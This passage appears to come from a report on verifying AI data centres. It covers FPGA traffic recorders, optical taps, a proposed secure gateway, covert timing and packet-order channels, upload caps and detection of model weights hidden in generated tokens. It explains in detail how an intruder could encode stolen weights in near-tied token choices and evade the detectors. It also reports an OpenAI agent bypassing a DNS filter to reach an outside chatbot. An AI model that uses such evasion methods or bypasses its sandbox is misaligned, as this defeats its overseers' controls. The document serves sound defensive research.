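| Ten times the output per GPU | 6 Tb/s |
| All three | 45 Tb/s |

Even the last row fits within the 60 Tb/s that Cankaya budgets for. If a cautious buyer wanted the hundredfold margin on top of the faster chips, the rate per pod would be 385,000 × 10 × 250 bytes per second, or 7.7 Gb/s. That comes to 6 Tb/s for the site, or 600 Tb/s with the margin, which would take 1,500 FPGAs and 3,000 transceivers. These would cost $8.85 million, about 0.1 per cent of the cost of Colossus 1, so the conclusion that the parts are cheap still holds.

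However, the margin is a guess. Cankaya describes the 600 Gb/s as a minimum and had no data on what AI sites send and receive. An operator trying to overwhelm the recorder would also send more than the average. The verifier could avoid this guess by sizing the recorder for the installed links, which inspectors can count and check. If 150 fibres leave the building and the equipment on each can send at most 400 Gb/s, no more than 60 Tb/s can get out.

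The $885,000 covers only parts, not engineering, installation, spare units or the physical protection that stops someone from laying a cable around the recorder. All traffic passes through the recorder, so the operator would also lose revenue if it broke. At $2 per million tokens, a price Cankaya uses, the site in the example earns about $2.2 million an hour. An hour's outage would cost more than twice as much as the parts, so the 24-hour test and the recovery test may matter more to the operator than the price.

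### What hardware has been shown to do

Stock exchanges provide the best evidence that FPGAs can capture traffic without loss. Financial regulators require complete records with exact times, and some traders would like to hide what they did. Arista, the network equipment maker that supplied the German exchange's dozens of recorders, described them in its own case study. Cankaya also lists a Napatech card that captures two 200 Gb/s links without loss and an LDA device that captures 100 Gb/s and timestamps traffic to within 100 picoseconds. These figures appear to come from the makers, so the cautions about data sheets apply.

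These recorders are only a partial precedent for a treaty because, like Google's checks on its own chips, they serve an owner who wants them to work. Their performance in the field also doesn't show how fast an FPGA can hash, since they mainly copy and timestamp packets.

The evidence for hashing at 400 Gb/s is a calculation by Cankaya, based on a SHA-3 circuit built by others. That circuit reached about 34 Gb/s on an older FPGA and used about 5,500 of its lookup tables, the small units from which an FPGA builds its circuits. Twelve copies would handle 400 Gb/s and need 66,000 tables, or 13 per cent of the 522,720 on a mid-range model that costs about $4,000. Cankaya adds another 5 to 10 per cent of the chip for reading packet headers, which other researchers have done at more than 1 Tb/s, and concludes that the whole task would use less than a quarter of the chip.

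That leaves plenty of room for error, but multiplying one circuit's speed by twelve assumes that the traffic can be divided evenly. A hash has to process its input in order, so twelve circuits can't compute a single hash of all the traffic any faster than one can. The FPGA must split the traffic into separate pieces, send each to a free circuit and keep the results in order. It also needs fast enough ports and memory for waiting packets. None of this seems especially difficult, and a bench test of one board would show whether it can keep up.

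Techniques for rewriting headers are more developed. The gateway must rewrite headers because an operator could hide messages in the parts that can vary. Cankaya and colleagues cite NetWarden, a 2020 system in which Xing, Kang and Chen used a programmable switch to clean up headers at 100 Gb/s while tracking 200,000 connections.

Whether 200,000 connections are enough depends on where the device sits. Cankaya and colleagues expect far fewer at the edge of a data centre. But their 100,000-GPU site generates 200 million tokens a second, and if each user receives between 10 and 100 tokens a second, between 2 and 20 million answers are in progress at once. A single central gateway could handle this only if equipment in front of it bundled many users into each connection. A 256-GPU pod has at most about 40,000 answers in progress, so one gateway per pod, which the paper also considers, would stay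 well below the limit. A throughput test with a single stream of packets would not reveal this limit.

Cankaya and colleagues report only one speed for their own gateway, about 39 megabits per second in a software simulation. That is about 2,600 times too slow for a 100 Gb/s link and about 20 times too slow for even a single pod. They wrote the simulation in the programming language Python, which is slow at this kind of work, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast a purpose-built device would run. They point out that a single Google server has processed 37 Gb/s of internet traffic with faster software.

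The gap still matters because each of the faster systems does only part of the gateway's job. The exchange's FPGAs copy packets, the Google server forwards them, and the programmable switch rewrites their headers. The gateway would have to rewrite headers with random numbers that both sides helped to choose, release packets on a fixed schedule, and hash their contents, all without falling behind. Hardware can quite likely do all this at 100 Gb/s, given how well the separate parts perform, but nobody appears to have measured it.

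### Why the same job is harder inside the cluster

Recording traffic on the internal network would cost far more than recording it at the edge, because there is far more traffic to process. In Cankaya's example, 256 links of 400 Gb/s connect each pod to the others. Counting both directions, they can carry 204.8 Tb/s, about 266,000 times the 0.77 Gb/s of text that leaves for the outside world. Hashing all of it would take 512 FPGAs per pod, or 400,000 for the site. They would cost $2 billion before transceivers, more than a fifth of the price of Colossus 1. Cankaya would therefore record only random samples of the traffic between pods.

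Processing the traffic within a rack would cost more. A GB300 GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second (14.4 Tb/s) with its neighbours over NVLink, which would take 36 FPGAs to handle. At $5,000 each, they would cost $180,000 per GPU, almost four times what Colossus 1 cost per GPU, including its buildings and power supply. A Vera Rubin GPU would need 60 FPGAs at the 3 terabytes a second that NVIDIA has listed since September 2026, or 72 at the 3.6 it listed before. Cheaper special-purpose chips would help, but they would have to be many times cheaper.

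Delay is the other obstacle. Suppose a model needs 120 exchanges between GPUs, one after another, to produce each token, and the whole step takes 30 milliseconds. A device that held packets for 10 milliseconds, as the gateway might at the edge, would add 1.2 seconds to every token.

A simpler device would add much less delay. Copper cables connect the GPUs within a rack, and one way to copy their signals is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal and sends it on. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop. Cankaya considers this significant and expects the next generation to be slower. In the example, 120 such delays add up to about 7 microseconds, which hardly matters in a 30-millisecond step. The delay could matter for software that makes many thousands of short exchanges, so the retimer would have to be tested with the programs the cluster actually runs.

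An in-line device that is too slow also does more damage inside an AI cluster than at the network edge. Many AI clusters avoid data loss by having a full port send its neighbours a signal to pause transmission briefly. The neighbours' own memory then fills up, and they send the pause signal further back. According to Bortok and Sheth, this spreads congestion, blocks unrelated traffic and occasionally locks up the whole exchange. A recorder that receives only a copy of the signal cannot cause these problems, but it also cannot pause the senders, so it misses any traffic that exceeds its speed.

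## Recording traffic with network taps

A recorder gets its copy of the traffic from a network tap. A *passive tap* is an optical splitter, a small glass component that diverts a fixed share of the light in a fibre to a second fibre that leads to the recorder. An *active tap* receives every packet and retransmits it.

Passive and active taps both allow detection, because they show the verifier what crossed a link and when, but only active taps allow enforcement. For example, an operator might hide a message in the gaps between packets. A passive tap records the gaps, so someone may notice the pattern later, but only after the message has left. An active tap can remove the message before it leaves by sending the packets on at regular intervals.

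An active tap also adds delay, and the link goes down if the tap fails. Whoever controls the tap can change the data, so an operator might fear that a foreign verifier would slip poisoned examples into a training run. A passive tap can't change the data because it only takes light out. For active taps, Cankaya suggests that the operator put a passive tap on either side and compare the data going in with the data coming out.

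### How much light a splitter can take

A splitter dims the link it copies. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

loss in dB = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that stays on the link)

If a tap leaves half the light on the link, the loss is about 3 dB. Losses along a link add up, and once the total exceeds the link's budget, the receiver can't read the signal reliably. A common type of 400 Gb/s link, 400G-DR4, has a budget of 3 dB. An even split would use all of it, leaving none for losses at the connectors.

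By Cankaya's figures, four connectors lose 0.35 dB each, and 100 metres of fibre loses 0.04 dB. The total is 1.44 dB, which leaves 1.56 dB of the 3 dB loss budget for the tap. An imperfect splitter loses up to 0.2 dB more, and splicing it into the fibre adds another 0.1 dB of loss.

| Share to link / share to recorder | Loss on the link | Budget left over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 3.3 dB | None (1.8 dB too much) |
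| 90 / 10 | 0.8 dB | 0.8 dB |
| 95 / 5 | 0.5 dB | 1.0 dB |

The uneven splits fit within the optical budget, but Cankaya counts anything with less than 1.5 dB to spare as marginal. The amount of light measured at receivers in Meta's data centres varies widely from link to link, so Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause noticeably more failures across a large site.

Taking less light also gives the recorder a weaker copy. The transmitters on these links typically send 1 to 2 milliwatts, so a tap that takes 10 per cent gets 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. The best ordinary receiver that Cankaya found for this speed needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so the copy from the weakest transmitters would be slightly too faint. A tap that takes 5 per cent would need a more sensitive type of receiver, which manufacturers already make in volume for long-distance links. The next generation of links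 sends signals twice as fast, and the best published receiver for them needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so taps on those links would probably need amplifiers.

Some links have almost no light to spare for a splitter. Many short connections inside a pod use multimode fibre, which is cheaper than the single-mode fibre in the example but can tolerate less loss. A 95/5 splitter works on these links only if the cable runs directly from one machine to the other, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength they use. Google's pods of TPUs, its own AI chips, are also hard to tap because they send light both ways through the same fibre and pass it through optical switches, which use up much of the spare light.

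### Where to put the taps

A tap deeper inside the data centre reveals more about the computation but is generally harder to install. The cost shares in the table are Cankaya's estimates and cover parts only.

| Location | What the tap reveals | Share of data-centre cost | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers, logins, files | About 0.01% | Work whose results stay inside |
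| Storage network | Data read, models loaded, training progress saved | 0.3–0.75% | Extra use of a model already loaded |
| Links between pods | Samples of what pods exchange in joint training | About 0.2% | Work that fits inside one pod |
| Optical links inside a pod | Samples of exchanges between racks or servers | Up to 1.5% | Work that fits inside one rack or server |
| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges between individual chips | No estimate | Work on a single chip |

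Cankaya puts the cost of tapping the storage network at 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the pod's value in one place and 0.6 to 0.75 per cent in another. The listed parts come to between $35,000 and $60,000 for a 256-GPU pod worth $12 million, which matches the lower range. Replacing transceivers that are incompatible with splitters would add almost $40,000 per pod, so the higher range probably includes them.

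Both figures assume that pods rarely use their storage links at full speed at the same time. The 128 storage ports of one pod could carry 25.6 Tb/s, but Cankaya provides for only about 3 Tb/s per pod and shares the hashing equipment among several pods. DeepSeek reports that traffic in its storage system peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second and averages about 3, which partly supports this assumption. The operator would still have to avoid scheduling too many large transfers at once.

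Traffic between pods is too heavy to record in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to an FPGA. Tapping only some of the links would be cheaper, but the operator could send hidden work over the others. Sampling 0.01 per cent of the traffic would produce about 20 Gb/s per pod, which one FPGA can process. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per pod.

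A small sample can be enough because the chips exchange long lists of numbers, and two different computations practically never produce the same list. The verifier would still have to repeat part of the declared work to identify which computation a sample came from. Baker and colleagues list this analysis as an unsolved problem, separate from building the taps.

Accelerators could record their own work instead, but this slows them down. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a study of the overhead of proving that an AI computation took place, cites a system that commits to intermediate results while it adapts a model to new data. That system made training 11 to 36 per cent slower. Hashing the data in the network would take this work off the accelerators.

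Supply may limit sampling more than cost does. Each pod needs an optical switch, and manufacturers made only about 10,000 of these switches in 2023. One market forecast puts production at over 50,000 a year by 2029, though Cankaya thinks this may be too low. Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI chips to reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, which would fill about 390,000 pods of 256. Equipping that many pods would take almost eight years at 50,000 switches a year. Cankaya therefore proposes starting with the edge, adding the storage network within about a year and equipping the links between pods over several years.

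### Copper links and very large pods

Passive taps can't split the signal in a copper cable, so a device has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct the data and send it on. One option is a retimer, which adds a delay of about 60 nanoseconds. Cankaya's other option is to modify the switch chip that connects the GPUs in a rack so that it copies a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port. This would add no delay, but only the switch's maker could do it, which for NVLink means NVIDIA. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

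The gap matters more as racks grow, because work that fits inside one rack never crosses an optical link between racks. NVIDIA's racks now link 72 GPUs by copper, and Cankaya expects a version called NVL576. Cankaya writes that a single NVL576 could train a model that would count as frontier today, but gives no calculation for this.

Google's pods raise the same problem on a larger scale, because each can contain over 9,000 TPUs. According to Cankaya, a developer could complete an entire frontier training run inside one pod, so taps between pods would record none of the traffic between its chips.

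Such a run would still need to bring instructions and training data into the pod and send the finished model out. Taps at the edge and on the storage network could catch these transfers. They would work less well against a run that generates most of its own training data, as reinforcement learning can. They could also miss secret extra use of a declared model, because that model is already in the chips' memory.

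Encryption could also prevent an auditor from reading the recorded traffic. With ordinary encryption of a data centre's internal traffic, the operator has the keys and can store them for a later audit. Confidential computing is designed to hide the keys even from the operator, and NVIDIA plans to extend it to more of its internal links. The auditor could then have a perfect record that neither they nor the operator can decrypt. Cankaya's simplest answer is to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Most AI chips other than NVIDIA's don't encrypt the links between them anyway.

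### The Secure Gateway Device

The edge recorder that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026 is an active tap called the Secure Gateway Device. It usually sits just inside the point where the site decrypts traffic from the internet, so it handles readable data. An answer to a customer passes through it as follows.

The gateway first replaces the parts of the packet header that could hide a message. For example, when a data centre opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and each choice could carry almost 15 bits. Setting these numbers by a fixed rule would remove the message, but outsiders who can predict some of them could hijack connections. The numbers therefore have to be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them alone, since it could hide messages in its choices.

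The operator and the verifier generate the random numbers together. Each has a device that produces a list of numbers and commits to it, for instance by publishing its hash. Both sides reveal their lists only after both have committed, so neither can adjust its list after seeing the other's. The gateway then combines the lists bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever the two bits differ. The result is random if at least one side chose its list at random. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk and the gateway uses them in strict order, so packets don't have to wait for them.

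For each connection, the gateway keeps a table of about 200 bytes with the original and replacement values, so replies still reach the right program. It then holds the packets in memory and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The gateway also hashes packet contents in groups. It leaves out the headers because operators don't normally store them, and a single missing bit would make the hash impossible to reproduce. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this so it can find the right prompts and answers when the verifier asks about that hash.

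Only the verifier needs to trust the processor that computes the hashes. Before the hashes leave, they pass through a device that the operator controls, which releases them at fixed times so that the processor can't use their timing to signal to the verifier. The operator's splitter copies every bit sent to the verifier, and the operator can recompute each hash from the stored data. A splitter behind the timing device lets the verifier check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

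Earlier devices that clean up headers assume that a single party owns and trusts them. Baker and colleagues describe another way to satisfy two parties, in which they agree on a simple public design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. The gateway does not need this mutual vetting, because each side can check the other's components by watching their inputs and outputs.

### Four premises and their weak points

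Cankaya and colleagues aim to make it infeasible to send the results of a hidden computation out of the data centre over the monitored links. This works only if all traffic passes through the gateway, the hashes bind the operator to what was sent, the operator can produce the data later, and any remaining leaks are small.

An operator who owns the building could get around the gateway with a hidden cable, a radio transmitter or signals sent through the power supply. Cankaya and colleagues say physical monitoring has to prevent this, but they leave its design to others. In the longer study, Cankaya reviews demonstrations of wireless leaks from isolated computers. One of the fastest used radio signals from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits a second at 3 metres and 100 at 7 metres. Cankaya considers the risk negligible if the site also uses jamming. Jamming seems necessary, because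 at 1,000 bits a second an operator could send about 320 megabytes in a month, which is a lot of text. A hidden optical fibre could carry far more, so inspectors would have to be confident of finding every cable.

A matching hash proves that the stored data is what left the site, but not that the declared model produced it. An operator could send out the results of secret work and later present them as ordinary customer traffic. To detect this, Cankaya and colleagues propose a separate verification facility that would repeat the computation and compare the results. The facility would not need to check every record. In the June version of their paper, they calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site has.

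The same arithmetic is a problem when an honest operator can't produce all the data. An operator who has lost one record in a thousand to disk failures would fail at least one of the 3,200 checks just as often. The verifier would therefore have to tolerate a few missing records, which a cheat could exploit, or require reliable backups.

Cankaya and colleagues mainly address the volume of data. They estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) for each year of traffic. They put the price of the hard drives at about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site. That price excludes backups and the servers that hold the drives, but the volume estimate is deliberately high because it assumes a full message for every token and no compression. The verifier would need up to 200 petabytes to store the hashes if every packet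 had its own, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

The paper acknowledges that its weakest premise is that leaks are small. The largest leak is through the model's answers, where the paper estimates that an operator could hide tens of megabits a second. Its main remedy is to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable. The design also places no limit on hidden messages going in, because customers can write whatever they like in a prompt. An operator could therefore send secret instructions to the chips, and the verifier would have to rely on stopping the results from coming out.

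### Leaks through timing and faked failures

Whether a leak counts as small depends on what the operator wants to smuggle out. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 GPUs that produces 100 million tokens a second. Smuggling out a thousandth of this output would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second, and a ten-thousandth would take 160 to 320 kilobits a second. Some valuable results are much smaller, such as a stolen password or the answer to a yes-or-no question. They accept that a gateway can't stop every bit and that other checks, such as taps inside the site, would have to detect the secret computation.

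Fixed release times stop the operator from leaking data through the exact moment each packet leaves, but the operator can still leak data by varying how many packets leave in each period. In a 10-millisecond period, a 100 Gb/s link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. Choosing a number from that range conveys about 19 bits, so with 100 periods a second, the operator could leak about 1.9 kilobits a second per link.

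The order of the packets could carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues say its capacity is potentially very high but give no figure. Suppose 1,000 connections each send one packet every 10 milliseconds. The operator can arrange these packets in 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × … × 1) orders. Choosing one conveys about 8,500 bits each time, or 850 kilobits a second, which is more than the operator needs to smuggle out a ten-thousandth of the site's output.

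To prevent both leaks, the gateway would send a fixed number of packets for each connection in each period, in an order it chooses. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to leak far less, but again give no figure. To keep the number fixed, the gateway would have to fill idle connections with dummy packets and delay packets on busy ones.

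An operator can also leak data by interrupting an answer at a chosen word and blaming a hardware failure. When Meta trained Llama 3, unexpected failures occurred about once in 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have 96 failures a day. If answers run to 8,000 tokens, each stopping point conveys about 13 bits, so Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 1 kilobit a day. The verifier would look for suspicious failure rates. If the leak were still too large, the gateway could interrupt some answers at random, so that nobody outside could tell these interruptions from the operator's.

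This estimate counts only hardware failures, but an operator could also blame software errors, which may be much more common. Cankaya assumes elsewhere that a site with 100,000 GPUs handles 10,000 requests a second. If one answer in 10,000 broke off, the operator could send 13 bits a second, or 1.1 megabits a day. This is about 900 times the estimate, but still only 140 kilobytes a day.

Cankaya roughly guesses that about 100 bits a second, or about a megabyte a day, could still get past a well-designed edge tap. This estimate presumably applies only if repeating the computations has already closed the leak through the model's answers. Cankaya had no data on the traffic of real AI sites and calls the size of these leaks the most important unknown for deciding whether edge taps are enough on their own. Nobody appears to have tested the countermeasures together on hardware, so all these figures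 are calculations.

### No prototype so far

No prototype or pilot of the gateway appears to have become public between April and early October 2026. The June version of the paper, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, still reports only the software simulation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a recent plan for verifying frontier training lists line-rate taps among its open problems. The study also mentions no published design for committing to the data AI chips exchange as it crosses the network. Private work may be under way, since Cankaya thanks the team at Amodo Design for starting its own research on taps.

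Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small demonstration with one server running a model, a gateway built from FPGAs, and a second server to check the results. They expect it to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts that cost less than the engineers' time. It would test whether the gateway can rewrite headers, keep to its schedule and produce hashes that the operator can reproduce, and security specialists could try to attack it. They regard this setup as representative of larger sites. That is plausible for the hashing, which can be scaled up by adding more of the same hardware, but a setup this small can't show whether a gateway can handle thousands of connections or whether guards can keep a hidden cable out of a large building.

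## Limits on how fast data can move

A passive tap records what leaves a data centre, but a thief may have the model by the time anyone reads the record. A bandwidth cap slows the theft by limiting how much data can cross a link each second, whatever the data contains.

A filter inspects data and blocks whatever looks forbidden, so it has to judge the content correctly. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes a filter for model weights. A language model scores how predictable each outgoing message is, and very unpredictable messages, such as raw weights, raise an alarm. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a careful thief can encode the weights in text that reads normally and gets a normal score.

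Disguising data doesn't get it around a rate cap, because disguised bits count toward the limit like any others. But a cap doesn't block any particular data, so a sender with enough time can get anything through.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the internet's address system, and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident is evidence that a software filter is not a physical limit. Similarly, an intruder who controls a router can raise a speed cap set in software, but can't make a link send data faster than its hardware allows.

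Researchers have proposed capping the speed of data transfer in two places. A cap at the edge of a site would slow the theft of model weights, while a cap between chips would let people use a model but not train a large one.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model is:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table also includes a model with 100 billion parameters, which takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

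| Rate | 1 terabyte | 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 320 Gb/s (the site with 100,000 GPUs) | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 27 minutes |
| 40 Mb/s | 2.3 days | 11 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 19 days |

Compressing the weights to half their size halves these times, but the theft takes ten times as long if the thief can use only a tenth of the permitted traffic because real customers need the rest.

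A cap that stretches a leak to 93 days gives the security team time to stop it, but the team still has to notice the theft. Rinberg and colleagues note that a leak lasting seconds is over before anyone can respond, whereas a team has a chance of stopping one that lasts days or weeks. If a leak takes many months, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

The cap also applies to the operator. At 1 Mb/s, the operator would need the same 93 days to send a new model to another of its data centres. It would probably use a separate route, such as encrypted drives under guard, which a thief could then target.

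### Upload limits for a site with customers

A site that serves customers has to send out their answers, so the cap can't be lower than this traffic. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the traffic might still be small enough. If the total data a company's servers send out while a model is in use is smaller than the model's weights, an intruder can't get the whole model out over the network, even with control of every server.

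Greenblatt's argument is based on how companies divide their spending between training and use. A company that mainly wants the most capable model would train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers then asked for vastly more tokens than the model was trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects the best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and perhaps fewer.

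The proposal works only at the lower end of this range. Suppose sending each token out of the site takes 0.1 bits, Greenblatt's optimistic figure. A model that generates as many tokens as it was trained on, 20 per parameter, sends out 20 × 0.1 = 2 bits per parameter, well below the 16 bits usually used to store one. If it generates 100 times as many, it sends out 200 bits per parameter, enough to carry the weights more than twelve times.

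Without compression, each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits to send. To get near 0.1 bits per token, Greenblatt suggests putting a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, outside the secure site. The weaker model predicts each token and the secure site sends only corrections, so predictable tokens require almost no data. In a small experiment with the Pythia family of open models, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token. Based on the results, Greenblatt thinks 0.1 bits is unlikely unless the company also trains the stronger model to be easier to predict.

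The extra data sent with each token would also have to shrink. The streaming format in Cankaya's traffic estimate uses 250 bytes (2,000 bits) to send a single token. Greenblatt would put ten tokens for each of 128 customers in one message. At 0.1 bits per token, that is 128 bits, plus a label of 8 or 16 bits.

To show what this could achieve, Greenblatt imagines a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, which is closer to Roger's result, they would take up 100 terabytes, the same size as the weights and a hundred times the size of a one-terabyte model.

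Model size therefore matters a great deal. In a later note, Greenblatt calls the strategy somewhat less compelling because OpenAI and others had begun to release smaller models. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. The shift to smaller models matters less than it might seem, because much of what such models generate is reasoning tokens that customers never need to receive.

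Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply stopping all but physical theft, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. An intruder could still use the model inside the site without copying it. Thieves could also carry out a drive or drill through a wall, but Greenblatt would consider it a big win if they had to do that.

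Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It announced these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, in *Activating ASL3 protections*, as one of more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be so low that even a thief who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set up the limits, the company also had to work out how data leaves its systems, which it says has helped it detect intrusions. The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

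More recent plans cover the content of the traffic as well as its volume. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated October 19, 2026, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a specific set of weights. It also signs all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare, harmless fault. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as those of February 2026, but the public roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers.

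### One-way links

A data diode is stricter than a rate cap because it reduces the rate in one direction to zero. In the usual optical design, one end of a fibre has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no software change can send data back along that fibre.

The sender also gets no confirmation that anything arrived, so it has to send extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. Most internet connections depend on replies, which can't cross the diode, so a computer on each side has to act as the other end of the connection.

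A diode pointing inwards could bring training data and software updates into a site that sends nothing out over the network. A diode alone can't protect a site that answers customers, because the answers need a way out. Such a site could receive prompts through a diode and send answers over a separate, slow link, whose speed would then determine how long a theft takes.

### Looking for weights hidden in answers

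If customers need too much text for a low cap, the defender can try to reduce how much stolen data a thief can hide in that text. Rinberg and colleagues propose a scheme for doing this. It assumes that an intruder controls the server that runs the model and an outside accomplice receives the answers. Where "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside" are both plausible, the intruder can pick "on" to send a 0 and "beside" to send a 1, and a customer reading the answer won't notice.

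The defence relies on how a language model generates text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers derived from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server checks a secret random sample. If the customer-facing server chose a different token from the one the seed should produce, the security team can investigate.

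The isolated server can check an answer faster than it could write it again, because it can read the finished text in a single pass and calculate which token should have come at each position, rather than generating one token at a time. A model typically processes text 3 to 10 times as fast this way as when it writes.

However, honest servers don't always produce the same output. Chips round numbers, and the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them, so two tokens with nearly equal scores can switch rank. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could happen to about 2 per cent of tokens. The checker has to tolerate such differences, so an intruder can hide data in them. If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the intruder's choice conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and zero for one.

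The checker classifies each token by estimating how likely it is that an honest rounding difference produced it. If that is likely, the token counts as safe. If it is unlikely, the token counts as suspicious when it is among the model's top few choices (the top eight in the main results) and dangerous otherwise.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the checker limited an intruder to less than 0.5 per cent of the data the tokens could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. At a site that sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

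The checker wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of honest tokens according to the main text, but 1 per cent according to the abstract. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. Even at that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs that generates 400 million tokens a second would have 40,000 false alarms a second if it checked every token.

Checking a small random sample of messages can be enough to detect data theft. A terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, randomly checking about 0.02 per cent of all messages would catch about 1,000 of those a day.

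The scheme also works only if the intruder cannot alter the logs, compromise the checking server or predict which answers it will check. Every answer must belong to a real prompt, and data must have no other way out, such as the timing of messages. The gateway described earlier deals with timing, but the logs and the checking server would need their own protection.

### From 0.1 bits per token to 40 Mb/s

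Cankaya and colleagues applied this result to a large site. Choosing freely from the tested model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens conveys about 17 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is a little under 0.1 bits. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden traffic could reach:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second, or 40 Mb/s

At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues calculate more than 200 days with the same 0.5 per cent because they assume much less traffic. The larger site would send out more than 70 terabytes of text a day, measured at 17 bits per token.

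The 40 Mb/s figure is a worst case. It assumes that every GPU is serving customers at full capacity, that the intruder controls all the answers, and that every token leaves the site. In practice, some GPUs would be idle or training, and reasoning tokens could stay inside. The 0.1 bits are also an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to achieve much less. The accomplice would also have to collect the answers, most of which go to ordinary customers.

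The estimate could also be too optimistic. The 0.5 per cent comes from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties. At the estimated rate, a 200-gigabyte model would take 11 hours to extract.

Hiding the seeds from the accomplice could reduce the leak. If 2 per cent of tokens offer a choice of two, the intruder can send about 0.02 bits per token, or 8 Mb/s from the larger site, and stealing a terabyte takes almost 12 days. This bound, which Rinberg and colleagues call a simplification, also assumes that the compromised server has too little time to search for answers with unusually many choices. If every server produced exactly repeatable results, the intruder could not use near-ties to hide data.

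Catching a slow leak also depends on how the defender combines evidence from many answers, which Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. On each of the four models tested, this rule gave a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of runs of 250 honest answers. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because that intruder picked only from the model's top choices and so never produced a dangerous token. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also took part in the study by Rinberg and colleagues.

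Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the rule with a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer contains more serious mismatches than honest rounding would explain, and falls when it doesn't. A mismatch counts for more if the two leading tokens were far from tied. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever setting it off, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and the server's behaviour stay like those used for calibration.

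The new method gave no false alarms in the tests and caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. When the intruder knew the seed and hid data only in near-ties, the method caught every attack that sent 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none at up to 0.03 bits per token, because honest mismatches on that model were more frequent and looked more like the attack.

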